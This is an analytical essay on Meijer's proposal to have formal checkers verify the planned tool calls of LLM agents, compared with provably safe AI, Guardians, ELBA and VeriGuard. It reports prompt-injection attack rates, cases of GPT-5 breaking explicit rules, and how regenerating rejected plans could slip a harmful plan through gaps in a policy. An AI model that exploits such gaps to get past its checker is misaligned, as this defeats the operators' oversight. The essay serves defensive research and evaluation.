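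If a solver finds the proof that a plan is safe, the model only has to write the plan, but people must trust a large, complicated solver that may fail to find a proof for a hard problem. If the model supplies the proof, people can rely on a much smaller checker, and the model may be able to prove things that a solver can't. But a safe plan can't run if the model fails to prove it safe.

The solver is the simpler choice for the car dealer's floor price. Proofs from the model would be more useful for complicated policies, but there is much less reason to ask for them because Universalis is simple.

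### The open-source version

At the end of the June talk, Meijer pointed the audience to Guardians, free software by Nada Amin of Harvard and other academics. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lists Guardians as an implementation of Meijer's essay, citing a 2026 reprint in Communications of the ACM.

As clauz3 describes it, Guardians checks a workflow in three ways:

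- It applies taint rules like the one for Michelle's mailbox. A rule can also name "sanitizers", which are steps that make tainted data safe to send.
- It runs security automata over the planned tool calls. Meijer's essay uses an automaton to monitor an agent at work, but Guardians can also apply one before anything runs.
- It uses Z3 to check preconditions, postconditions and frame conditions.

Automata are useful for rules about order. clauz3's *Guardians Synergies* gives the example of a rule that an approval must come before any transfer of money. The automaton would start in a "not approved" state and move to "approved" when it reached the approval step. If it reached a transfer first, it would move to an error state and the checker would reject the plan. A postcondition that covered only the final balance would miss this error, because the balance is the same whichever step comes first.

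By this account, Guardians finds the proofs itself and doesn't ask the model for them. The people who operate the agent write the policy.

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the clauz3 documentation reports a test of Guardians, though the documentation proposes turning the mailbox attack into a shared benchmark. Meijer conceded in the essay that nobody had formally measured how writing a plan first affects an agent's ability to answer questions.

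The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' ELBA system. Its agents write programs in Haskell, and the type checker rejects any program that uses a forbidden operation. An agent can read some data and then write another program, so it doesn't have to plan everything in advance, but the new program must follow rules at least as strict. For rules about where data may go, ELBA also needs checks at run time, as Meijer's concession would suggest.

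Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA with four models on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. The models resisted all the standard prompt injections even without a policy, so the researchers strengthened the attack by forcing parts of the agent to follow the planted instructions. Between 16% and 42% of 735 attacks then succeeded without a policy, depending on the model, and none succeeded with one. However, the agents completed fewer legitimate tasks when a policy was in place.

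## How does his proposal compare with provably safe AI, and where can it fail?

AI companies try to make the model itself safe, mostly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In the mid-2025 essay that presented Universalis, Meijer wrote that this approach is neither scalable nor compositional. He would leave the models unconstrained and enforce safety on top of them with formal methods.

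His stated reason is that safety depends on context. A hospital's agent must read patient records, but a car dealer's agent should not. Written rules suit this because they are easy to combine. A company can require a plan to pass both a privacy rule and a spending rule. If it instead trains a model to follow a new rule, it has to test whether the model still follows the old ones. Meijer doesn't say this explicitly, but it is probably what he means by "compositional".

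Because nobody can formally specify a safe answer, Meijer would check only actions. In his June 2026 talk he also played down the danger of answers, saying that "some human has to act on words to make them dangerous." But he had just listed bomb-making and drug synthesis among the things models learn from the internet. A model can explain how to build a bomb without calling any tool, and a checker that inspects only tool calls would not detect this. His method could therefore, at most, replace training as a way to control actions.

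A policy covers only what someone thought to write down, while training can make a model refuse requests that nobody listed. In the AgentHarm benchmark, for example, an agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, although its instructions don't mention forgery. A policy that covers only outgoing mail and bank transfers would let the forgery through.

Unwritten expectations like this are common. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety policy and another 19 gave it only broad goals, such as discretion, which together make up 85% of the total. Only five had concrete rules, all for agents with a narrow job such as airline bookings. This suggests that a checker for a general-purpose assistant would have few ready-made rules to work with, although a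 company that is liable for its agent has more reason to write rules than a benchmark designer does.

Training and instructions are not enough either. When Hong and colleagues gave GPT-5 explicit rules, it still broke at least one rule in 20–23% of ordinary tasks. The sensible response is to use proofs as well as training and instructions. Meijer himself wrote in *Guardians of the Agents* that real security is usually "a series of hoops," so it is hard to see why he wants to remove the safeguard inside the model.

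### One workflow or the whole world?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro have a much larger goal than Meijer. They want to use proofs to control artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they expect to surpass the best human experts. Meijer cited their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) when he first proposed proof-carrying code for AI in 2024. Tegmark and Omohundro start from the premise that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. Like Meijer, they would let AI write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. A checker can be very short; one for the proof language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python.

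Meijer puts his checker between an agent and its tools. Tegmark and Omohundro would also build checkers into hardware. A computer chip would run only programs that came with a safety proof, and a DNA synthesizer would accept only orders that came with one. They also expect the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. AI would discover useful methods, and people would use other AI tools to turn those methods into ordinary code they could verify. Meijer keeps the neural network and checks only what it proposes to do.

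Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a safety property has no proof, the rules describing the system allow a violation, which a hostile AGI might find. Meijer's use of an SMT solver is similar, since the solver looks for a proof or a counterexample. But the theorem applies only to the property people wrote and the system as they described it. For example, a proof that a synthesizer cannot make any virus on a list doesn't cover viruses missing from the list.

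Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this kind of research a common structure. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. They divide a safety guarantee into three parts, and Meijer's scheme has a counterpart for each:

| Part | Guaranteed safe AI | Meijer's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world | Tool contracts, such as which files a deletion removes |
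| Specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | The policy and the contract for the user's task |
| Verifier | Software that proves the AI meets the specification, or limits the probability that it doesn't | An SMT solver or a proof checker |

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank the ways of building each part by how much safety each would provide. Meijer's policy would probably reach level 3 of 7 for specifications, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. A solver's proof would reach about level 9 of 10 for verifiers, because it rules out any violation within the world model.

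Meijer's method offers a narrower guarantee than provably safe AI. For an agent that diagnoses patients, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a model of the human body and of the outside causes of disease. Meijer's method would need only rules about the agent's actions, such as a maximum dose for each drug. Those rules are far easier to write and check, but a plan could stay within every limit and still give a patient the wrong drug.

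The two approaches do share a way of handling human behavior, which is hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do and proving the system safe for all of them. Meijer's car-sale check does this on a small scale by covering every price a customer could offer.

The British research agency ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple led it at first, and Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, now directs it. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency has since moved effort from the programme's machine-learning work to its tools for modelling and proof. It has also made cybersecurity the main focus of the programme's applications work.

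The programme's core mission is still to build a mathematical toolkit for assurance, and ARIA expects the first efforts to focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers already have exact descriptions of software and chips, and have used solvers to check chip designs for decades. The change therefore brings the programme closer to the kind of problem Meijer chose.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

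Some critics doubt that anyone can prove a powerful AI safe in the real world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a proof based on current physics "might go out the window when physics next gets revised."

Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably reply that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. A new theory of quantum gravity would not change how a door lock works. They concede a more serious difficulty, that physics alone cannot settle many of the facts that matter for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on details of human cells that people must learn from data and may get wrong.

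A related objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that an AI could carry out a dangerous, complicated plan only if the world were predictable enough to model. This second argument is weaker, because an AI might predict the world well without people having a model they can read and check. A safety proof also has to cover every plan the system might carry out, while an attacker needs only one that works.

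Meijer avoids most of this difficulty because his checker examines who will receive an email and where its contents came from, and doesn't predict what happens after it arrives. His world model is small enough for people to write by hand, but it can be wrong. If the company's address list still includes someone who left last week, the checker will treat that person as a colleague.

### Is the scheme "watertight"?

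In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer said that an independent checker would reject any false proof, "so we're watertight." He is largely right about that step, though people still need to trust the checker and the machine that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. But for an agent that reads office email, other parts of the scheme are much more likely to fail.

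The proposal can fail when the model translates the user's request into a specification. Suppose someone asks an agent to "clear out last year's invoices", meaning that it should move them to an archive. If the model writes a specification that requires deletion, the agent can plan to delete the invoices and prove that the plan meets the specification. The proof would be correct, but the agent would delete records the user wanted to keep. If somebody had written a separate rule against deleting financial records, that rule would stop the plan.

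Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain in charge of specifications, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem with specifications in *VeriGuard*, a system that turns plain-language safety requests into verified rules. They warn that users must check the formal constraints themselves, because the language model that writes them makes mistakes. The system can ask about ambiguous requests, but when no user is available it chooses the most plausible reading. Software can also help people find mistakes in a rule. The verifier in Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), released in August, uses Z3 to prove properties of access rules or produce a counterexample.

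The scheme also depends on each tool behaving as its contract specifies. For example, an update might make a calendar tool email everyone named in an appointment, while its contract still mentions only saving the appointment. The checker would approve a plan to add a confidential meeting about someone's dismissal to the calendar, and the tool would then email that person.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how such errors add up. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least:

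(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a workflow makes ten tool calls, and each has at most a 1% chance of breaking its contract. The formula puts the guarantee at 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, even though the proof contains no mistake. Monitoring the tools as they run would help. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for self-driving cars, which they say should switch to a backup when the proof's assumptions stop being true.

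A correct rule can also block something the user legitimately wants. If Michelle asks her agent to send a summary of a dispute to her outside lawyer, the taint rule will reject the plan because the summary comes from her mailbox. Meijer accepts such mistakes and would ask for another plan. But every plan that does what Michelle asked breaks the rule, so somebody has to grant an exception. If this happens often, people will start clicking "Allow" without reading, as they do with the pop-ups Meijer dislikes.

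Discarding rejected plans and generating new ones may also make a harmful plan more likely to run. Meijer says that regenerating a plan costs nothing, so the agent can keep trying until one passes. Suppose that out of every 1,000 plans a model might write for a difficult request, 10 are safe and pass the check, 5 are harmful but pass because of a gap in the rules, and the checker rejects the other 985. With one attempt, the chance that a harmful plan runs is 0.5%. If the agent keeps trying until a plan passes, the chance is 5 in 15, or one in three.

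These numbers are invented and the conclusion is an inference, but it fits Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines optimize for it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate for this reason, especially when the AI is good at planning. A model that learned from each rejection could find gaps faster than one that guessed at random. Meijer could reduce the risk by limiting attempts and sending repeated failures to a person.

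### Results from related systems

No available study tests Meijer's own scheme, but two have tested parts of the idea. After reviewing benchmarks, Hong and colleagues examined three detailed policies: for an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant that handles medical records. Language models wrote most of the medical policy because the researchers couldn't find a suitable one. Hong's team then judged which requirements ordinary software could enforce with certainty.

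| Policy | Enforceable requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| Car | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| Total | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Most of these requirements needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before canceling it. Only five of the 93 needed rules about the order of actions or the flow of information, the kinds that security automata and taint analysis handle. Many companies could therefore get much of the benefit by adding checks to their tools, without asking an agent for a complete plan.

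The remaining requirements often depend on judgment. The airline's agent, for example, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing this requirement with a weaker but more precise rule, which blocks compensation until the customer mentions the word "compensation". Software can enforce the new rule, but the agent could offer money to a customer who used the word without asking for any. The rule would also block compensation for a customer who asked for "something to make up for the delay".

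Hong and colleagues also measured whether the checks made agents less useful. With the checks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on the car tasks and from 59% to 67% on the medical ones. On the airline tasks it went from 68% to 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers think the checks helped because a blocked agent received an explanation and could try something else. Retrying can therefore be useful in ordinary work, even if unlimited retries are risky.

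VeriGuard is closer to Meijer's proposal because it uses formal verification. A language model writes a safety policy as a Python function, and a verifier tries to prove that the function meets its contract. The finished policy then checks each action before the agent takes it. Miculicich and colleagues tested the system with four models on a benchmark of attacks against agents. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 50–64% of the time on average, depending on the model, but none succeeded with VeriGuard.

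However, a simpler defense that asked a language model to judge each action also stopped every attack. VeriGuard interfered less with legitimate work. Agents using it completed 57–85% of their tasks on average, compared with 40–68% for the simpler defense. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, attacks had already stopped succeeding before they added formal verification. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that the proofs stopped any attacks, though the proofs might matter against attacks it doesn't include.

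The proofs also don't cover the language model that, while the agent is running, extracts the facts the verified function needs, such as the recipient of an email. If the model misreads the recipient, the function will correctly apply its rule to the wrong person. VeriGuard can also be too strict. In a test of rules for web browsing, it caught at least 99% of forbidden actions, but the rules permitted 5–9% of the actions it blocked.

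Both studies checked actions one at a time, so neither shows how much usefulness an agent loses when it must finish its plan before reading any data. That loss should be greatest for jobs like the to-do list, where the steps depend on the data. Hong and colleagues list CaMeL among the defenses that separate an agent's sequence of steps from the data it handles, so it is closer to Meijer's design in this respect.

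An agent could recover some of this usefulness by planning in stages, as ELBA's agents do, with a new check at each stage. But if the model reads an attacker's email before it writes the next stage, the email can influence the plan again. The early plan would no longer protect the user, whose safety would then depend entirely on the policy.
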